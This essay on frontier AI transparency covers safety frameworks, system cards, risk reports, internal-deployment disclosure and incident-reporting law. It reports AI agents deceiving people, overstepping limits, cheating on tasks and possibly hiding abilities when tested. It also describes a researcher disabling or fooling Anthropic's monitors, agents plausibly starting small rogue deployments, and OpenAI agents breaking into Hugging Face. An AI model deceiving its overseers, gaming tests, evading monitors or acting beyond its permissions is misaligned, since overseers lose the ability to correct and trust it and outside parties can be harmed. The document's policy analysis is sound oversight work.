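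The ranking of companies is less reliable than these findings about wording. The researchers scored whether a framework included a commitment, not how good the commitment was, so a company could set its danger threshold far too high and still earn marks for having one. They assessed only the frameworks, so a company with careful staff but a sketchy document would score badly. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers wider practice, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent, whereas this ranking puts Meta slightly ahead. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 per cent. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check them.

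### How promises change

xAI gives the clearest example of why dates and old versions matter. A draft of its framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework came out in August without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also found that xAI had dropped a commitment to let outside experts attack its safeguards. In its place was a statement that the company "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications.

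Anthropic made a bigger change more openly. Its main safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment to pause even if other companies did not. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

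The case for the change is that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies take the lead and the public is no safer. An honest revision is also better than a promise the company would break under pressure. But the new condition makes the promise weakest in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Outsiders also can't easily check whether Anthropic has a significant lead, because they would need to know what its rivals have built but not released.

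In exchange, Anthropic committed to regular risk reports and to roadmaps for its safety work. It replaced a promise about what it would do with a promise to tell people how dangerous it thinks its models are. The reports can still be useful, but only if somebody else can act on them.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, lists the change among several retreats. Calvin also objects that a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025, contains no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company has taken, including supporting SB 53 and delaying a powerful model, Mythos. Both lists may well be accurate, but Calvin's complaint about the framework still points to a problem for regulators.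 If a company keeps an ambitious policy alongside a narrower one written for the law, the state may be able to enforce only the narrower one, so readers need to know which promises carry a penalty if broken.

### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide to implementing SB 53 by Scott Singer and colleagues, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Too little detail leaves nothing to enforce, while too much could lock in today's test methods and add to the incentive that California's fines already give companies to promise little.

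The EU asks for more than California does. Under its Code of Practice, companies must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California asks large developers only to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds", which a company could do with a paragraph on its general philosophy.

A sensible test is whether two informed strangers would agree on whether the company had broken its promise. "We may consider pausing if risks become severe" fails. "If a model completes this set of tasks, the board must approve any release and we will publish its reasons within 30 days" passes, and it still leaves the engineers free to change their safeguards. A framework should be precise about what triggers a response, who decides and by when, but can be less specific about technique. Stelling and colleagues note that, alternatively, an outside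 auditor could hold a company to account for what it does even if its public commitments are loose.

Some critics think companies shouldn't write these standards at all. The advocacy group ARI argues that people who might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. In recommendations that Newsom published on 18 November 2026, a group of experts similarly proposed that the state set baseline standards for every AI company, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

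These proposals are not law, and a state standard needs measurable requirements. The scores above suggest that a legislature could require a named risk officer, an internal audit and a board committee now, because those practices already exist. It could wait to set numerical limits for dangerous abilities until the science is better.

### Publishing how a model should behave

A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's model spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes what the developer wants the model to do. It covers, for example, when the model should refuse a request, whose instructions take priority if they conflict, and what the model should do if it disagrees with its user. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to describing their models' intended behaviour, as Alan Chan of the research institute GovAI notes in a 2026 brief.

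In their essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Kokotajlo and Ball argue for publication mainly on democratic grounds. As AI systems spread through the economy and government, people deserve to know what goals and principles companies train these systems to follow. Publication should also bring mistakes to light sooner, much as publishing a program's code tends to make it more secure. And if users can tell which behaviour is unintended, researchers can collect examples and study why training went wrong.

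Suppose a specification says that a chatbot must not favour its maker's products. Anyone can test this by asking the chatbot for a thousand product recommendations and counting how many favour the maker. If 700 do, and rival products are just as good, the company needs to explain why. Without the specification, the company could reply that it never claimed the chatbot was neutral.

A clean result would prove much less. Developers typically train a model to follow a specification by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be in line with it, and the model may instead learn to give answers that look right to the judges. It may behave well on the questions that testers think of and badly on others. A company could also train a model on goals that it left out of the published specification. Outsiders would need the training data and the instructions to the judges to compare what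 the company wrote with what it rewarded, and even those records would show only what the company tried to teach.

METR found in early 2026 that leading companies' AI agents routinely took deceptive or unauthorised steps to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. No developer would write such behaviour into a specification. A published specification is therefore best treated as a standard that outsiders can use to complain when a model misbehaves, not as evidence that the model follows it.

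### What a reader needs to interpret a test score

System cards can be long. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, counted 122 pages in Anthropic's card for its Opus and Sonnet models in July 2025, with about 36 on tests for severe risks. A long card doesn't help readers if it omits the facts they need to interpret the test scores. METR's staff contributed to STREAM, a reporting standard that sets out what companies should share to show that their tests are rigorous. It currently focuses on chemical and biological weapons, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

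Readers need to know how hard the testers tried. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the testers gave it too little time or no tools, or tested a version trained to refuse. Readers also need to know the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 5 per cent of the time, a user who tries ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that fails all 20 attempts in a test could still have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

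A score also needs to be compared with how well people do without the model. OpenAI's threshold concerns how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021, so a direct test would give one group of novices the model and another only the older tools. If the first group gets 60 per cent of a plan right and the second gets 40, the model has added 20 percentage points. A card that reported only the 60 per cent would omit this difference. With ten people in each group, though, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

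Companies' tests vary widely in how directly they bear on such thresholds. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, Anthropic ran trials with novices, measured how well the model could automate work on acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. The trials address the threshold almost directly. A good LAB-Bench score shows only that the model can supply a lot of biological information, which textbooks also contain.

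The threshold matters as much as the score, and the company should set it before the test. Otherwise it can look at the result and then decide that it is acceptable. A careful company also leaves a safety margin, because users may get a model to do more than the testers did.

It also matters who ran the test. The Future of Life Institute found that one company's only published tests for deception and scheming came from an outside evaluator, Apollo Research, which compared the model with people and other AI systems. Outside testing is more credible if readers know how independent the tester was and what access it had, and METR's staff have helped write another standard, AEF-1, on those points. Readers can learn less from government testing than from company testing. In June 2026 the White House asked companies to submit their best models voluntarily before release, but the testing framework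 was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Nobody has to publish the results or say which companies took part.

thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, estimated that AI had sped up the company's research by at least 1.5 times. That number is hard to use without knowing what sped up, compared with which period, and how sure the company was. Six weeks later, METR published its own estimate from inside Anthropic, finding that the company was improving its models at about twice the rate it had managed from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The two estimates are compatible, but METR's range includes values below Anthropic's minimum, and only METR indicated how far off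 its estimate could be.

Accurately reported test results can still mislead. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than in ordinary use, for example by hiding an ability or by being unusually well behaved. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that this worried her less when a model had to answer at once. A model that reasons at length first has room to work out that it is being evaluated and what impression to give, and testers who can't read the reasoning may not notice. Cheating can also make scores too high, and METR found it in some of agents' apparent successes on long tasks. Companies should therefore state on the card whether the testers could read the model's reasoning and whether they checked the successes for cheating.

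### Risk reports or safety cases

Somebody has to combine promises, behaviour and test results into an overall judgement, and people disagree about what form that judgement should take. A safety case usually argues that the model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. A risk report collects the evidence for and against danger and may leave the conclusion to the reader.

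Kokotajlo and Ball want companies to publish safety cases. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, argues that this would have bad effects on the people who write them. A researcher whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. The company probably wouldn't stop if the argument failed, so the researcher would be under pressure to make it look good. Greenblatt doubts that companies will produce safety cases that hold up against the risks that worry him most. He also thinks checking whether a company has followed its safety framework isn't enough, because the frameworks are weak and vague.

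His risk report would contain all significant evidence about present and near-future risk. That includes security breaches, cases of models misbehaving, lapses in following the company's own policies, staff interviews, and questions where there is too little evidence to rule out a danger. Experts without financial ties to AI companies would review the report, ask for more information if needed, and say publicly whether the company's redactions had removed anything important.

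Greenblatt himself gives a good argument for the opposing view: developers should bear the burden of proof, because evidence will be sparse and companies can avoid looking for what they don't want to find. The public may take a thin risk report to mean "there's no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas a failed safety case would suggest that "the AI companies can't argue for safety", which sounds like a reason to stop.

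He agrees about the burden of proof but expects that companies would write bad safety cases and that pointing out the flaws wouldn't move anyone to act. This is a guess about politics and could be wrong. If a regulator could block a release, a poor safety case would have consequences, and the argument for requiring safety cases would be much stronger. No American state has that power today, so his preference for evidence seems right for now. He would also accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where reviewers could criticise it.

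Because a full report is expensive, Greenblatt suggests that the requirement might begin only when AI speeds up algorithmic progress at least 1.5 times, or when it could do some entry-level technical jobs. Anthropic may have passed the first threshold. METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the doubling in the company's rate of improvement, which would mean a speedup of more than 1.5 times. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which isn't quite the same as algorithmic progress, and its estimate is very uncertain.

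### METR's Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026, METR published a report similar to what Greenblatt proposed, except that it covered four companies at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information about how they used them. The report covers the situation in February and March. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the evidence.

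| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Companies' accounts of internal use, six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges | Software work that takes experts days or weeks, where progress is cheap to check; much weaker at strategy, stealth and outwitting opponents |
| Would they attempt harm? | Incidents from system cards, companies' private reports and METR's own tests | They often deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks; METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios |
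| Could they get away with it? | Facts about model design, experiments on models' reasoning, an attack on one company's monitoring | Monitoring caught many cases, but its quality varied and METR found ways to disable or fool it |

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

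To test Anthropic's monitoring, a METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks, playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Present models do their hard thinking in readable text, so METR judged that they would struggle to evade monitoring in the same way. This is much more informative than a company's statement that its monitoring works, because readers can see that the conclusion would fail if a future model could plan without writing anything down.

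Parts of the report still depend on the companies' word. All four said they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable, which outsiders can't confirm. METR partly checked how far the models depended on written reasoning by testing them without it on four benchmarks. METR could not ask for a detailed description of training, and the companies could redact their answers. These limits matter most for the second question, since the way a company trains a model probably affects whether it will misbehave, and a record of incidents leaves out any that nobody noticed.

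METR is probably right that a periodic report on a whole company is more promising for this risk than a system card for each release. A card describes one model on the day customers get it, when staff may already have been using it, or a stronger one, for months. But a periodic report can also go out of date. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face two months after this one.

In June 2025, well before the report, METR published its views on what companies should share about the risks of frontier models. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR called for more information about training and about the abilities of internal models, including those never released to the public. If facts are too sensitive to publish, METR reportedly suggests that companies share them with governments, outside researchers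 or a trusted intermediary.

### When reviewer and company disagree

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 was a good test of outside review. METR examined the section on AI that automates AI research, with access to a private version and a large amount of other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Cotra, who read METR's work and Anthropic's published policy, thinks the company has crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

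Both can be true, since an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. But an ordinary reader of Anthropic's report could not have spotted the problem, because the evidence was private. The disagreement is as much about a promise as about a judgement. If crossing a line triggers stricter measures and the company decides for itself whether it has crossed it, a small difference in interpretation could postpone those measures.

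Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. This is roughly what Greenblatt asked for. Redactions made the larger report that METR published with the review, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, harder to interpret. That report drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates. The report also leaves out METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration down and some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk.

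The public knows the estimate but not all of the reasons for it. Members of the British Parliament asked for the full text. In a letter of 4 December, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused, saying that the missing details could help other developers move faster. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions and accepts that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The chair of the committee, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that commercial sensitivity justified not publishing the report but did not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

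Anthropic has since agreed to a more regular arrangement. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of the company's own risk team, except to user data, legal material and details of model design. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish, and it can ask for redactions only in categories defined in advance. This is better than negotiating each deletion, because readers will at least know what kinds of fact may be missing. But METR won't have access to details of model design, and the reassurance it gave in May about monitoring depended partly on knowing how the models were designed.

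## Disclosing how models are used inside the company

Because a system card describes a released model, it can lag behind what the company's own staff are using. METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic gives an idea of how far. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, a model it had released, estimated that the company was improving its models 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Three of those finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

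Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it. Models used this way write training code, run experiments, test other models and maintain the company's systems. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn that a misaligned or compromised model in this position could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in the company's code or poison the training data of the next model. The next model's system card could then report every test accurately and still not reveal the damage. Thieves might also steal a model that nobody outside the company knows exists, and insiders could misuse it without external scrutiny.

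Companies have good reason to use a model internally first, since their staff can find faults before customers do. Anthropic, for example, stress-tested Claude Mythos Preview for 24 hours before letting employees use it widely. But outsiders who have to wait for a public release can't ask whether 24 hours was enough until employees are already using the model.

### What Charnock and colleagues would have companies disclose

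Earlier writers mostly counted a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company could use it. Charnock and colleagues instead count any model that does "privileged tasks", meaning work that shapes the company's AI research, development or infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. A released model might go on writing training code for its successor, and the company's duty to report on it would then continue under this definition, whereas under the older one it would end when the model was released.

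The new definition excludes an unreleased model that nobody is using for such work, although a thief could still steal it. Charnock and colleagues prefer to treat unreleased models as a separate topic. But one of their questions is how internally deployed models differ in ability from public ones, and by their definition a model can be both internally deployed and public. A law based on their list would need to include questions specifically about unreleased models.

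The list has fifteen questions in four categories. The table gives one from each.

| Category | Example question | Benefit | Company's likely objection | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Is the internal model a variant of a public one? | Shows what safety training it probably had | Reveals a new model well before release | Tell auditors and regulators first, publish after a short delay |
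| Usage | Do models work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? | Indicates how large an accident could become | Reveals how the company works; high autonomy attracts criticism | Publish a general summary, give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety measures | Has the company tested whether a model can fool its monitors? | Gives evidence that the safeguards work | Shows attackers where the gaps are | Publish a general account, send documents securely to vetted outsiders |
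| Governance | Which internal uses does the company prohibit? | Shows whether it has considered the main dangers | Exposes weak or missing rules | Publish a summary, let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

The remedies protect a company's secrets better than they protect it from embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues admit that a regulator may still find a company's practices inadequate when the company files privately. That is little reason to drop the filing, since finding inadequate practices is the regulator's job.

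They would start with four questions that they think would burden companies little: which worrying behaviours a company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last is probably the most useful because its answer is a number. But if ten experts must check 1,000 changes a day, each change gets less than five minutes, and the company could still report that humans review everything. The company would also need to disclose how reviewers work and how many defects they miss.

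A company could answer these questions in its system cards instead of starting a new document, but work that isn't tied to a particular release, such as a long research project, might then go unreported. Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate report whenever internal use changes significantly, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. A company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its last report.

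Outsiders may have no way to check any of this. Charnock and colleagues think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and regulators can use it later. That seems too optimistic for internal use, where outsiders might never find out that a statement was false. A better answer is to give an outside evaluator access to the models, as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI did for METR's report in May.

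### Measuring how far AI research is automated

If AI does more of a company's research, the company may improve its models faster while its staff understand less of the process. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose fourteen measures for tracking this. Several of them concern what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

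Automation can widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can check and researchers lose touch with the details. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept.

A company could disclose the share of its AI-produced work that turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. It could disclose the share of sabotage attempts that its monitors catch in a controlled test. It could also publish a list of the actions its agents may take without human approval. The list would take little work to produce, but teams would have to keep it up to date.

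Some measures come from the accounts, such as capital share, which is computing costs as a percentage of all AI research and development spending. A company that spends 8 billion dollars on computing and 2 billion on other AI research and development has a capital share of 80 per cent. If its computing costs rise to 18 billion the next year and its other spending stays the same, the share rises to 90 per cent. The increase could mean that agents are replacing researchers, or just that the company trained a much larger model. Chan and colleagues therefore want people to read the measures together. For instance, more AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if defects were rising too.

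They suggest that companies report four of the measures to governments in confidence, perhaps with only industry totals made public. The four are AI's role in important decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert research, the division of computing between activities, and capital share.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that, for all such measures, nobody has said what value would mean too much risk. Without a limit, a regulator can watch a number rise but has no agreed point at which to act, so the figures alone won't restrain a company. Measurement still shouldn't wait, because anyone who wants to set a limit will need several years, or at least several quarters, of figures.

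### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

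Anthropic worked this out from Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged that it used its own models to rate the tasks, so Claude helped judge how much of the work Claude had done. The line between AL3 and AL4 depends on how closely a person directed the work, which may be hard to tell from a chat log. An outside evaluator could rate a sample of the same tasks by hand, and the index would be much easier to trust if the two sets of ratings agreed.

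Anthropic also published figures on monitoring. An automatic monitor checks every agent action before it takes effect. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and people see about 50 of those. Readers can't tell from these figures whether the agents behaved well or the monitors missed things. To tell, they would also need to know how many planted attacks the monitors catch, which Anthropic did not publish. METR's researcher had already shown that someone could fool Anthropic's earlier monitors with modest effort.

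OpenAI published its own measures the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output.

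| Published figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Claude "leads" 26% of the work (Anthropic) | Work in which AI does most of a task under supervision | How much the supervisor contributed |
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Code that the company accepted into its systems | How difficult or important the code was |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Time that agents spent running | Whether they achieved anything |
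| Models improving 1.9 times as fast (METR, on Anthropic) | Growth in benchmark scores | Progress on work that is hard to check |

These figures don't show which company is further ahead. OpenAI's ratio means that agents account for about 76 per cent of all hours worked, but comparing that with Anthropic's 26 per cent doesn't show that OpenAI is three times as automated. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment adds eight hours to OpenAI's figure but might add nothing to Anthropic's. Even the two Anthropic figures measure different things, because writing code is only one part of research.

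Self-reported speedups are the hardest to interpret. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. A simple formula shows how a large gain for individuals can shrink across a whole company, where *p* is the share of the work that AI helps with and *s* is how much faster that part goes:

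overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

If AI does half the work 12 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the company moves only about 1.8 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast model would only double the company's speed. The other half could include human review of code, which The Decoder reports has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR (2026) had objected to similar evidence in May, in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the staff survey was small and its questions too coarse. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research long before automating all of it.

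Definitions also get lost when others repeat the figures. Anthropic reported that during one week in July about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For the part of that research done by AI, the share was about 12 per cent. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluation as safety work. But Scripps News reported that 6 to 12 per cent of the company's computing was "dedicated to safety monitoring". Monitoring is a different activity, and the company's total computing is larger than the computing it uses for research and development.

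Companies could report their use of models in a common format. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale of how much of the work AI does, and OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of the kinds of work, from deciding what to study to communicating results. If every company reported how much of each kind of work its AI did at each level of the scale, outsiders could compare them. Epoch AI hopes the list will give companies a common vocabulary. OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself, so the companies may be willing to accept a standard form.

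### Internal-use summaries under state law

California and New York require large developers to publicly disclose their internal use of models only in general terms. A developer's safety framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, but it does not have to name the models in use or describe their abilities.

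The results of the company's assessments go to officials instead. California's SB 53 requires companies to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Under New York's RAISE Act, they will go to DIGIT, a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to The National Law Review, the department's current guidance gives companies 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter to file, unless DIGIT agrees in writing to another reasonable schedule. New York has already opened its online registration portal, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws.

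The public will not see these confidential summaries, and officials may not learn much from them, because the statutes do not say which facts about internal use a summary must include. The statutes also limit the summaries to catastrophic risk, so a summary might not mention a model that quietly undermined a company's safety research unless someone could foresee this leading to a disaster on the scale the law describes. New York could fill this gap through its power to add reporting requirements by regulation, and Charnock and colleagues' list would be a good place to start.

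The EU's Code of Practice is more specific in requiring a company's report on a model to describe how the company has used it and expects to use it, including for developing and evaluating other models. But the report isn't due until the model is released.

### If a company moves a third of its computing

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a company gives a third of its computing power to an unreleased model that will work as a team of researchers. Neither the public nor rivals would know unless someone leaked it. New York's guidance would allow the company to file its summary for that quarter as late as 30 April, and the summary would not have to mention how much computing power the model uses. A regulator could therefore read that the company considers the risk from internal use low without learning that internal use has grown greatly.

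If the company announced everything on the first day, the public and the regulator would know about the change, but rivals would also learn that the model was good enough to justify the expense, and might move their own computing to match. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that companies disclose such figures privately, or publish them only in rounded or relative form.

Relative figures can reveal more than they seem to. OpenAI reported that after it restricted work on its Astra models in August, the number of chips allocated to them in one set of training runs fell 59.2 per cent in a week. The allocation to other models rose 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the loss. Anyone can calculate from those three numbers that Astra had held about a quarter of the chips in those runs. OpenAI had started to release Astra by the time it published the figures,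 so the disclosure probably did little harm, but it would matter if the model were still secret.

The figures also show why regulators need the whole allocation, not just one model's share. A report on Astra alone would have suggested that OpenAI had slowed down, when most of the computing had moved to other models.

An industry average would reveal less about each company. Suppose four companies each use 12 per cent of their computing this way, and one of them jumps to 33 per cent. The average rises to about 17 per cent. A rival that hasn't changed its own share can tell that another company's share has risen, but not which one. If the average covered only two companies, the rival would know which company it was.

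| Form of disclosure | Public learns | Regulator learns | Rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary, as the state laws require now | Nothing specific | The company's view of the risk, up to four months late | Nothing |
| Full public announcement | The model, its work and the computing | The same, at once | The same, at once |
| Prompt private filing, short public statement, later industry average | That a stronger model is at work, what it does and which safeguards apply; the trend later | Everything, within days | That the model exists, but not the size of the investment |

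The last option comes closest to informing the public and the regulator without helping the rival, though the rival can still read the public statement. That short statement should cover what bears on danger, such as whether the internal model is much more capable than the public ones and how many of its changes to training a person reviews. The private filing should add the exact share of computing, the test results and the details of the monitoring. An outside evaluator should see both, so that someone other than the company and the regulator can say whether the public version is misleading.

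This could already be a problem. METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic argued for redacting METR's later study because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a good reason to withhold a method but a much weaker reason to understate how fast a company is moving, since a rival can't copy a speed. Companies also seem to guard facts about speed more closely than facts about danger. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which asked whether agents could go rogue inside four companies, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it marks. In the November study of how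 fast Anthropic was moving, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

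## Reporting incidents

Incident reports often concern a company's internal use of its models too, but they describe what has already gone wrong rather than risks the company believes it is managing. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they started from OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a research model that only the company's staff could use.

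An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event that has caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, because of luck or a safeguard. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. If an AI agent escapes from its test environment and wipes another company's database, that is an incident. If an alarm stops the agent before it does any harm, that is a near miss. A flaw in the test environment is a hazard even if no agent finds it.

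Official definitions of an incident differ. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI news that labels an event an "incident" if harm has happened and a "hazard" if it plausibly could. The monitor classifies the event in OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) as an incident because users lost their data. Software generated that label, so it isn't an official ruling.

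Incident reports have a clearer use than most AI disclosures because their readers can act on them at once. The victim can change stolen passwords, other developers can look for the same flaw in their own test environments, and officials can ask whether the testing should continue. But deciding which events a company must report is very hard. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 actions by its agents in August 2026. If each had counted as a reportable near miss, the company would have had to file nearly 700 reports a day, most of them probably about minor events.

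### What companies must report, and when

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) avoids this flood with a narrow definition. A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
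4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A cyberattack that cost 900 million dollars and hurt nobody would probably fall outside the first three items, because the law's threshold for a catastrophe is a billion dollars. Only the fourth item covers near misses, and a company must judge how far an event raises the risk of a disaster before it can tell whether the event has to be reported.

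New York's RAISE Act has the same wording on deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The EU's AI Act is broader. Its "serious incidents" include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Each requires some harm, though not 50 victims. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

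| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that it happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The provider becomes aware that its model was involved |
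| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services; urgent cases to the police or another suitable authority | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services; urgent cases as in California | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose an alarm goes off on a Monday, engineers have good reason to believe by Wednesday that a model caused a reportable incident, and investigators confirm it three weeks after the alarm. New York's deadline would be that first Saturday. California doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that its 15 days began only at confirmation, and file more than five weeks after the alarm. New York's wording, quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, rules out most of that argument, and The National Law Review advises companies not to assume they can wait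 for an investigation to finish. Both states let a company amend its report later, which makes early filing less risky.

The public sees very little of this. CalMatters (2025) reports that in California even the copies of incident reports that legislators receive may be redacted. The state's anonymised yearly summary won't help much, because there are perhaps half a dozen large developers. The public would learn almost nothing from a count of two or three incidents, and any useful description would identify the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that reports under the EU Code don't go to the public either.

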